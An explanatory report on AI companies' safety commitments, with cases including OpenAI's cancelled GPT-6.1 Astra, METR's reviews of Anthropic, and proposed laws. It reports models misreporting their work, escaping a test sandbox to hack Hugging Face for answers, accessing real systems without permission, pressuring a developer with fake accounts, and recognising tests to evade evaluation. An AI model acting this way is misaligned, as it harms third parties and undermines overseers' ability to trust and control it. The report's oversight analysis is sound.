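On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI gave up a model it could have sold, since Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing hard tasks unaided.

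This is the clearest known case of a developer holding back a model because of its own tests. It is less clear which standard the model failed to meet. The thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are levels of dangerous capability, such as skill at cyberattacks, but GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on alignment, or how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" but gave no pass mark. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI applied a standard set beforehand or decided after seeing the results, and they can't check whether its next model meets the same standard.

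The decision probably cost OpenAI weeks or months of sales rather than its place in the market, because GPT-6 Astra had come out less than four weeks earlier. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorization. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. If AI companies resemble the facilities in Short and Toffel's study, which kept their promises more often under close surveillance, this decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do under less scrutiny.

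### Safeguards added before release

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company used them because it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons.

Doubt was enough to trigger the safeguards under a rule Anthropic had adopted in October 2024. Its staff had to make "an affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, so an ambiguous result counted as a fail. Fewer dangerous models are released without the safeguards under that rule than under one that requires the company to prove the danger first.

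Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better classifiers, and that it could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place without help from other companies or governments. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have built them without the policy. Some competitors now use similar classifiers, perhaps because they followed Anthropic's example or perhaps because such safeguards were becoming normal anyway. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with putting the safeguards in place but considers them only modestly stronger. He also says the company changed some of its requirements when they were inconvenient.

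OpenAI faced the possibility of heavier restrictions under its own framework in the summer of 2026. A model reaches the framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. If a model reached this threshold, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards.

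In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Astra, which was still in development, was not involved. The table gives the order of events, mostly from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
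|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the hack. After the incident, it pauses some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it can't rule out that Astra is Critical, and tightens security and monitoring |
| 18 August | OpenAI says its largest planned training run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run under new security requirements |
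| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical and judges its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI acted before it was sure, and it reports that the stricter security caused "great cost and delays" for its research. Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Fortune (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped parts of its development over safety.

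But OpenAI continued smaller-scale development under tighter controls, and it began the two-week pause in response to the hack. By the time it formally designated Astra as Critical, it had already written the new requirements and restarted the large run, so its promise to halt never forced it to stop work on a model it had already declared Critical. OpenAI could also end any such halt by writing the required standards itself.

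The evidence that the new safeguards were adequate also came from OpenAI's own tests. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Other layers of protection may have caught some of the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face hack, which tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

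A score of zero on a test modelled on one known incident is limited evidence of how Astra would behave in other situations, especially since OpenAI had just trained it to respect security restrictions. The tests for GPT-6.1 Astra later that month at least showed that OpenAI's alignment testing could produce a result the company didn't want.

### Rules that companies read narrowly

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as having reached its High threshold for cyberattack capability, the lower of its two thresholds. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this threshold but was "activating the associated safeguards".

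The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, alleged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked a required set of safeguards meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it also called the wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said a model needed these safeguards only if it combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work alone for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated that ability.

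Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. This weakens its defence. OpenAI left safeguards out because nobody had shown that its model was above a threshold, but it lacked a good test that could have shown this. Anthropic, by contrast, had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't show that the model was below one.

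Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. People who already distrust a company may read its rules harshly, so an interpretation from before the dispute is better evidence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, treated the cyber threshold as the only one that triggered safeguards against misalignment. That supports the Midas Project's interpretation, although this commentator was also critical of OpenAI. OpenAI may sincerely have meant something narrower, but at least one careful reader understood the published wording differently ten months before the release.

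The dispute resumed after the Hugging Face hack. The two models had reportedly worked alone for days, which looks like long-range autonomy. Several AI safety experts also thought the models had reached the Critical threshold (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*).

OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers. On 1 September, it said Astra was the first model it had designated Critical, so it had not given that label to either model involved in the hack.

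Tyler Johnson, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the models crossed the threshold on a plain reading, but conceded that the words "of all severity levels" were open to interpretation. The hack may not have involved the most serious kinds of flaw. The critics have a stronger case on the second condition for Critical, which doesn't mention severity but does require a "novel" strategy and a "hardened" target. Nobody outside OpenAI can settle whether the attack on Hugging Face met either requirement. OpenAI paused some training after the hack anyway, so the missing label may have made little practical difference, but it left outsiders without a clear test of whether the company had kept its promise.

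The safety framework xAI published in August 2025 barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the limit was meant to guard against losing control of an AI system, a danger that is arguably greater with a model that carries out tasks. The precise limit made the apparent breach visible, but it didn't stop the release because the framework had no penalty for exceeding it.

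xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. In Gujarat, a large cluster of readings just under the legal limit was a sign of false reporting. One score under a limit isn't a cluster, and xAI may simply have trained the model until it met the standard. To find out whether the model had become more honest or had only learned to pass, someone would have to test it with questions that xAI hadn't seen.

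Google's case depends on what counts as a new model. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, it updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations still applied. It later added that it had run further safety tests before launch.

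Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. If so, Google gave a misleading answer, and for seven days outsiders could consult only the previous model's published evaluations. Google may still have tested the newer model before the update.

All of these complaints come at least partly from the Midas Project, a watchdog that looks for violations and has little reason to publicise releases where a company did what it had promised. Its list therefore isn't a fair sample of how companies interpret their rules.

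### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy committed it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Its new requirements included risk reports every three to six months, outside review of those reports in some circumstances, and a public list of safety goals. Anthropic promised to grade its own progress towards these goals but said the goals were not hard commitments.

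The company gave several reasons. Judging whether a model had reached a threshold was much harder than it had expected, especially in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also done less than it hoped. It also thought one company might not be able to achieve the strongest safeguards alone. Some of them would have to withstand the most capable state hackers, and a RAND report had described that level of security as "currently not possible".

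Anthropic also argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others continued, because the companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace of AI development. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a more revealing reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But the German banks in Behn and colleagues' study reported lower risk when their estimates determined how much capital they had to hold. A company that must stop work if its model crosses a threshold has a similar incentive to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it.

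If Karnofsky is right, a softer rule could lead Anthropic to measure risk more honestly, but it also requires the company to do less about that risk. In the deterrence inequality, version 3.0 may make outsiders more likely to discover a problem, but it reduces the penalty that follows. Anthropic could avoid this trade-off by letting someone else judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, which would ease the pressure on its staff without removing the consequence.

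Critics doubt the old promise was ever worth much. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has replaced hard commitments with arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable. In Anthropic's defence, it changed the rule openly and before the higher thresholds applied. It says it could instead have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, which outsiders would have found harder to detect.

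OpenAI's pause that summer is some evidence about how much a company loses by stopping alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause days after Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down. OpenAI still released its model within three weeks of the announcement. Stopping some training for two weeks while a rival continues apparently doesn't seriously hurt a company. Anthropic was worried about a much longer stop, which nobody has tested.

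OpenAI announced its own rewrite in the same August post. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company considered its original framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. Most of the changes it had already made were stricter controls, such as monitoring more of its training. A company may have good reasons to replace a rule just as its models reach the highest threshold, but outsiders then cannot see whether it would have followed the original.

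### Promises that depend on competitors

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025).

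OpenAI's reasoning works best for misuse, because blocking criminals on one model achieves less if they can already get the same help from an unprotected one. The reasoning works badly for the risk that a company's own model will act without permission, because a competitor's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's models less likely to break out of a test.

Such clauses can also lower standards across an industry. Suppose three companies each block 99% of dangerous requests, and one of them then releases a model that blocks only 80%. The second could drop to 90% and still be more protective than the first. The third could then cite both to justify weakening its own safeguards. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment would at least let outsiders see this happening.

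In version 3.0, by contrast, Anthropic specifies when competitors' behaviour would make it do more. This applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, into one.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
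| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments applies when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for dropping the pause, and it is when commercial pressure to continue would be strongest. The commitments to delay also depend on evidence about competitors' unreleased models and safeguards, and Anthropic admits it will often lack that evidence.

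### A threshold that Anthropic said it had crossed

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. By then, the threshold could be met by either observed or expected acceleration. Anthropic said it based its judgement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Days earlier, METR had estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as before late 2025.

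Under Version 3.0, Anthropic planned to respond to this threshold by running ambitious projects to improve security, keeping and analysing records of all its critical AI development, and testing its models systematically for dangerous tendencies. Its own staff would have to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It would also report on all of this work and submit the report to at least one outside reviewer. These tasks are substantial, but none requires Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. Anthropic would have to delay only in the first two situations in the table.

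The declaration therefore committed Anthropic to much less than it would have under a policy that required a pause. In February, shortly before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below a threshold for automating AI research. Nine months later, under the softer policy, it declared a similar threshold crossed before it was sure. Karnofsky's argument would predict this change, but Anthropic's models had also improved a great deal in between, and it is unclear from the sequence whether the change came from the softer policy or the better models.

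A company preparing to sell shares can face lawsuits if it leaves an important risk out of its filings, so it has a reason to disclose one early. Rapidly accelerating research may also attract investors. Anthropic's statement could well be accurate, but it is weaker evidence of candor than it would be if the company had only stood to lose by making it.

### What companies don't report

Outsiders know about these events because a company announced them, a journalist found out or a watchdog compared public documents. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, Anthropic said it had found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). If Anthropic found this only because another company's incident prompted it to look, even the developers don't know about all their near misses.

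Companies also choose how much to reveal. Fortune (2026) reported that, days after the hack became public, the security company Penligent listed eight things OpenAI had not yet explained, including how the model got out and what it accessed. Some delay is reasonable while engineers fix the flaws. But outsiders lacked the facts they needed to judge whether the models had reached the Critical threshold, and OpenAI decided when to release them.

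The number of releases a company is known to have stopped is therefore a poor measure of how strict it is. Suppose two companies each develop ten models that a careful outsider would hold back, and the strict company stops eight while the lenient one stops two. If the strict company publicises only two of its eight cancellations and the lenient one publicises both of its own, outsiders will see two cancelled releases at each.

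The known cases are better evidence of how companies can respond than of how often they respond in each way. OpenAI was willing to cancel a release, and Anthropic was willing to add safeguards when in doubt. xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own numerical limit. To estimate how common each response is, outsiders would need a dated record of every threshold decision, including those for models that passed and models that were never released. Clinical trial registers provide something similar for medical research, because they show which studies researchers started as well as which they published.

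## What outside reviewers found when they checked AI companies' self-assessments

Since 2025, a few outside reviewers have seen evidence omitted from AI companies' public safety reports. METR has the longest record of such reviews because Anthropic has asked it several times to assess the company's risk reports. Readers can compare each of Anthropic's conclusions with that of a reviewer who saw unpublished evidence.

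| METR's review | Anthropic's claim | What METR saw | Verdict | What Anthropic withheld from the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal documents, answers from staff | Agreed | Some technical details, which METR thought reasonable |
| May 2026 | Very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research | Internal material, including answers to over two dozen questions | Agreed, but found the report's own evidence inadequate | No specific redactions |
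| October 2026 | Low risk of catastrophe from misalignment | The internal version of the report and nothing else | Agreed, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited | Some examples in the report, but nothing in METR's review |
| November 2026 | Low risk from automated research, which AI had sped up by less than a factor of two | Private report, internal data, about 15 interviews | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

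METR agreed all four times that the risk was low or very low, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because its reasons for agreeing changed and its criticisms grew more serious.

### Four agreements for different reasons

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. It said the models were unreliable at complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide their reasoning during them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the first of these three claims and mostly agreed with the other two.

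METR's questions also led Anthropic to correct a mistake. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it wanted to rely on, including that training had not penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Monitors read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and a model penalised for expressing them may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure from training was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

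An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. Casper and colleagues found few documented responses when outsiders reported problems, but in this case Anthropic had invited the reviewer and was still writing the document under review.

METR still had to take a lot on trust. It planned interviews to test whether employees' understanding matched Anthropic's answers, but completed only one before it finished. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power went into the newer model.

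In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

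METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but it probably would have disagreed based on the report alone. It was persuaded by evidence that appeared after the model's release, such as its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. That evidence supports the conclusion but can't have justified the release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on material from an earlier review, including five passages that Anthropic had cut from a public report.

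By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but only as a best guess. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because training or safeguards would stop them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

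The material Anthropic withheld also mattered more than it had a year earlier. In 2025, METR thought the cuts were harmless. In October 2026, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples missing from the public version. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, even though Anthropic made no cuts to the review itself.

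A safety argument based on models' limited capabilities will not hold for long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If models become capable enough to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic will need a much stronger case that they are well behaved or well guarded, and METR found that case weak.

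### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

A central question in Anthropic's August report was how much AI had sped up the company's own research. The published text described the gain as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the copy that METR read was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that copy was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

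In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. They also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research, which was a doubling of the pace of progress.

Anthropic's public sentence matched its own best estimate, so it wasn't false. But it left out uncertainty that would have made readers question whether the company had reached its threshold. A company that grades itself can mislead readers this way without lying, and nobody could have shown the omission from the public report alone.

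METR based its criticism on a much larger investigation. Its staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

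There was about a 40% chance that the true figure was above two, if the confidence interval is treated roughly as a range of probabilities, so nobody could say confidently which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Its estimate for Anthropic fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers in the index. This may be because the earlier figures for Anthropic's models had been too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure of that too.

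METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, so readers couldn't check much of the assessment. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable aim, especially for anyone worried about a race, but withholding this information also protects the company's business, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing text served each purpose.

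Cotra (2026) concluded from the published report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra works at METR but had not seen the redacted parts. Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR published, which is consistent with outside pressure having some effect. However, the company had already warned in a securities filing that it might soon meet the threshold, so it may have made the declaration without that pressure.

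### What the company had not found itself

A reviewer who works from the company's own files can't see what the company has missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, staff gathering transcripts to share with METR noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

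The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automated filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no further cases as serious. Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth incident, but it might not have done so without having to prepare for METR's review. Preparing for an outside review can therefore improve a company's own work.

Less encouragingly, two reviews by METR (2026) could not take the fourth incident into account because nobody had found it yet. It happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on that model's sabotage risk and thought the evidence was generally clear. In May, it reviewed the report on automated research. Knowing about the incident might not have changed either verdict, because Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without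 internet access, and a faulty set-up had connected it to the real internet.

An outside review may also cover only part of a company's report. METR's two reviews of the August report covered misalignment and automated research. The Next Web thought the most serious disclosure was in a different part of the report, on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic itself reported that, for about eleven months, the filters meant to stop models from helping with such weapons had not run on contractors' 133 million conversations. Readers who heard only that METR had reviewed the August report could easily have assumed that its reviews covered this too.

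### Outside tests that confirmed a company's bad news

The clearest agreement between a company and an outside tester concerns cyberattacks. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical before releasing it in September 2026. Three months later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had not planted any way in, and both models did original security research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

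The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168. The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The task was easier than a real attack in some ways, because no defenders responded and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. But the gap between these models and the earlier one is still large.

Agreement was easier to reach here than on misalignment because a model either takes over the network or doesn't. OpenAI's rating was fairly credible even before the British tests because a company's bad news about its own model usually is, although a model's reputation for being powerful may attract some customers.

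The institute ran those tests with the models' safeguards off, to find out what the models could do. The results confirmed OpenAI's judgement of the danger, but they do not show that releasing the model was safe. OpenAI's decision to release it depended on the safeguards being good enough to stop criminals from using those abilities, and these tests did not measure that.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

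In autumn 2026, both companies agreed to work much more closely with outside evaluators by taking on embedded assessors, who have access close to that of an employee. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff equipment, desks and internal tools, with access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The company compared them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee.

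In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope.

There is a strong case that outside reviewers find more when companies give them more access. METR's lightest review, in October 2026, used only the company's report, while its most detailed one used interviews and internal data and produced a specific correction to a public claim. Outside reviewers have also found weaknesses in the systems two companies use to monitor their own AI agents. But a reviewer's independence also depends on terms other than access.

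AI companies choose their own reviewers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists requirements for evaluators, including expertise and owning no shares in the company they evaluate, but Anthropic decides who meets them. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors became more honest under a system in which the plants no longer picked them.

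METR takes no money from AI companies for its assessments. It says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But companies do give it free tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models. Anthropic supplied the tokens for the November assessment, and METR used them mostly for data analysis.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has at the company. Anthropic's comparison of METR to bank examiners fails here, because a bank can't dismiss its government examiners. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but it could keep that pledge and still replace METR with a more lenient reviewer.

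That possibility matters even though the companies pay METR no fees. METR can't do its most important work without their data, so it needs them to keep granting access, much as the Gujarat auditors needed repeat business. It has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as well as Anthropic, so one company's refusal wouldn't end its work, but a reputation for harshness might lead several to refuse.

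**Who can cut the report?** The companies can, though the terms have varied.

| Work | What the company could do to the reviewer's report |
|---|---|
| METR's 2025 review | Check it before publication, under a confidentiality agreement |
| METR's October 2026 review | Veto it or cut any part |
| METR's November 2026 assessment | Cut any information that wasn't public |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Cut material in agreed categories, but not veto findings |
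| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Cut confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's new terms are better than its old ones because it has given up its veto and can cut only passages that fall into agreed categories. But the company still decides which passages those are. According to Anthropic, its other evaluators, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

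In November, METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's own conclusions depended on the missing evidence, so readers would at least know how much to take on trust. Large cuts aren't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

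Anthropic aimed to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators. If a government paid evaluators and guaranteed their access, companies would have much less power over them. Until then, a company that dislikes a reviewer's findings can respond in ways that a polluting plant under the Gujarat reform could not.

### Friends, funders and a small staff

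Gyges also argues that METR is too close to Anthropic socially and financially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with close personal ties to a client would normally have to stand aside.

The financial argument is less direct. Coefficient Giving is a large funder of AI safety work, and its main backers are investors in Anthropic. It funded the organisation from which METR later separated and a programme at the RAND Corporation that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that this money was meant for METR from the start but has no proof. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and co-wrote the 2025 report that METR reviewed.

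In practice, METR responds by refusing payment, disclosing the ties and publishing criticism. The criticism is some evidence of its independence, since a reviewer that wanted only to please Anthropic would probably not have called its case far from adequate or written that the company may have crossed its own threshold. In a small field, the people who know enough to evaluate these models have often worked or studied with the people who build them, so a rule against all ties might leave few competent reviewers.

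This doesn't fully answer Gyges, because each time METR also concluded that the risk was low, which was the conclusion Anthropic most needed. That conclusion may have been true. Giving the same evidence to a second team without METR's ties, then comparing the verdicts, would show whether those ties have softened METR's judgement. OpenAI's use of four assessors could allow a similar comparison if their scopes overlap.

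A simpler problem is that METR is small. It has told journalists that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic employs thousands. The November assessment took about six person-months and covered one question at one company. More funding could let METR hire more people, but Anthropic expects its models to improve faster, which would make each assessment go out of date sooner.

### Where better access does not help

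Even fully independent reviewers don't know how to measure some of the risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests. The companies' claims are also often too vague to prove or disprove.

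Cotra therefore thinks that talk of "auditing" is premature, and that outside investigators should spend more of their time producing and publishing new evidence. Companies could then try each other's safety methods, and scientists who don't profit from faster development could join the debate. Readers could also judge whether an evaluator had done a good job, which is probably the best answer to doubts about METR's ties. But this works only if companies allow the evidence to be published, and in November Anthropic withheld most of what mattered.

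Audits can be useful even before the science of AI risk is settled. METR, for example, caught a miscounted survey answer, a wrong answer about training and a misleadingly confident sentence. Reviewers can already check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion, though they are much less able to determine what the risk is.

Models that recognise tests make this worse. In 2025, METR warned that Claude Opus 4 might be able to recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and thought Anthropic had been too confident that its alignment tests were unaffected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its argument that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

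Suppose testers catch 90% of the unsafe models that don't recognise a test. If 80% of unsafe models do recognise it and behave well, the testers catch only 18% of all unsafe models. A second team using a similar test would mostly miss the same models, just as repeated laboratory tests missed the Volkswagen cars that were programmed to detect them.

During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute and Anthropic agreed that it was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were in a test. Improved training would mean the newer models are safer, but if they recognised the test,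 the results are weak evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that outsiders' new access produces useful results. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has partly answered this. According to EconoTimes, she said that evaluators need expertise suited to the system, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Evaluators may also need a copy of the model to repeat a test. Testing only the model can miss the effect of the software around it, which may let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An assessor working inside the company can ask for these things, but the company still has to provide them, and someone still has to work out which tests would reveal a dangerous model.

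## Laws and proposals for outside standards, audits and penalties

METR's staff work inside Anthropic with the company's permission, but a government can demand documents, fine a company or forbid a release without the company's consent. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most capable AI models, and the European Union has a code of practice backed by a law, the AI Act. The table shows who does each of the four jobs under these rules.

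| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | Company | Company | Company | Company, within the code's requirements |
| Who measures | Company | Company | Company | Company, usually with outside evaluators |
| Who chooses and pays the checker | No outside audit required | No outside audit required | Company hires an independent auditor | Company appoints the evaluators |
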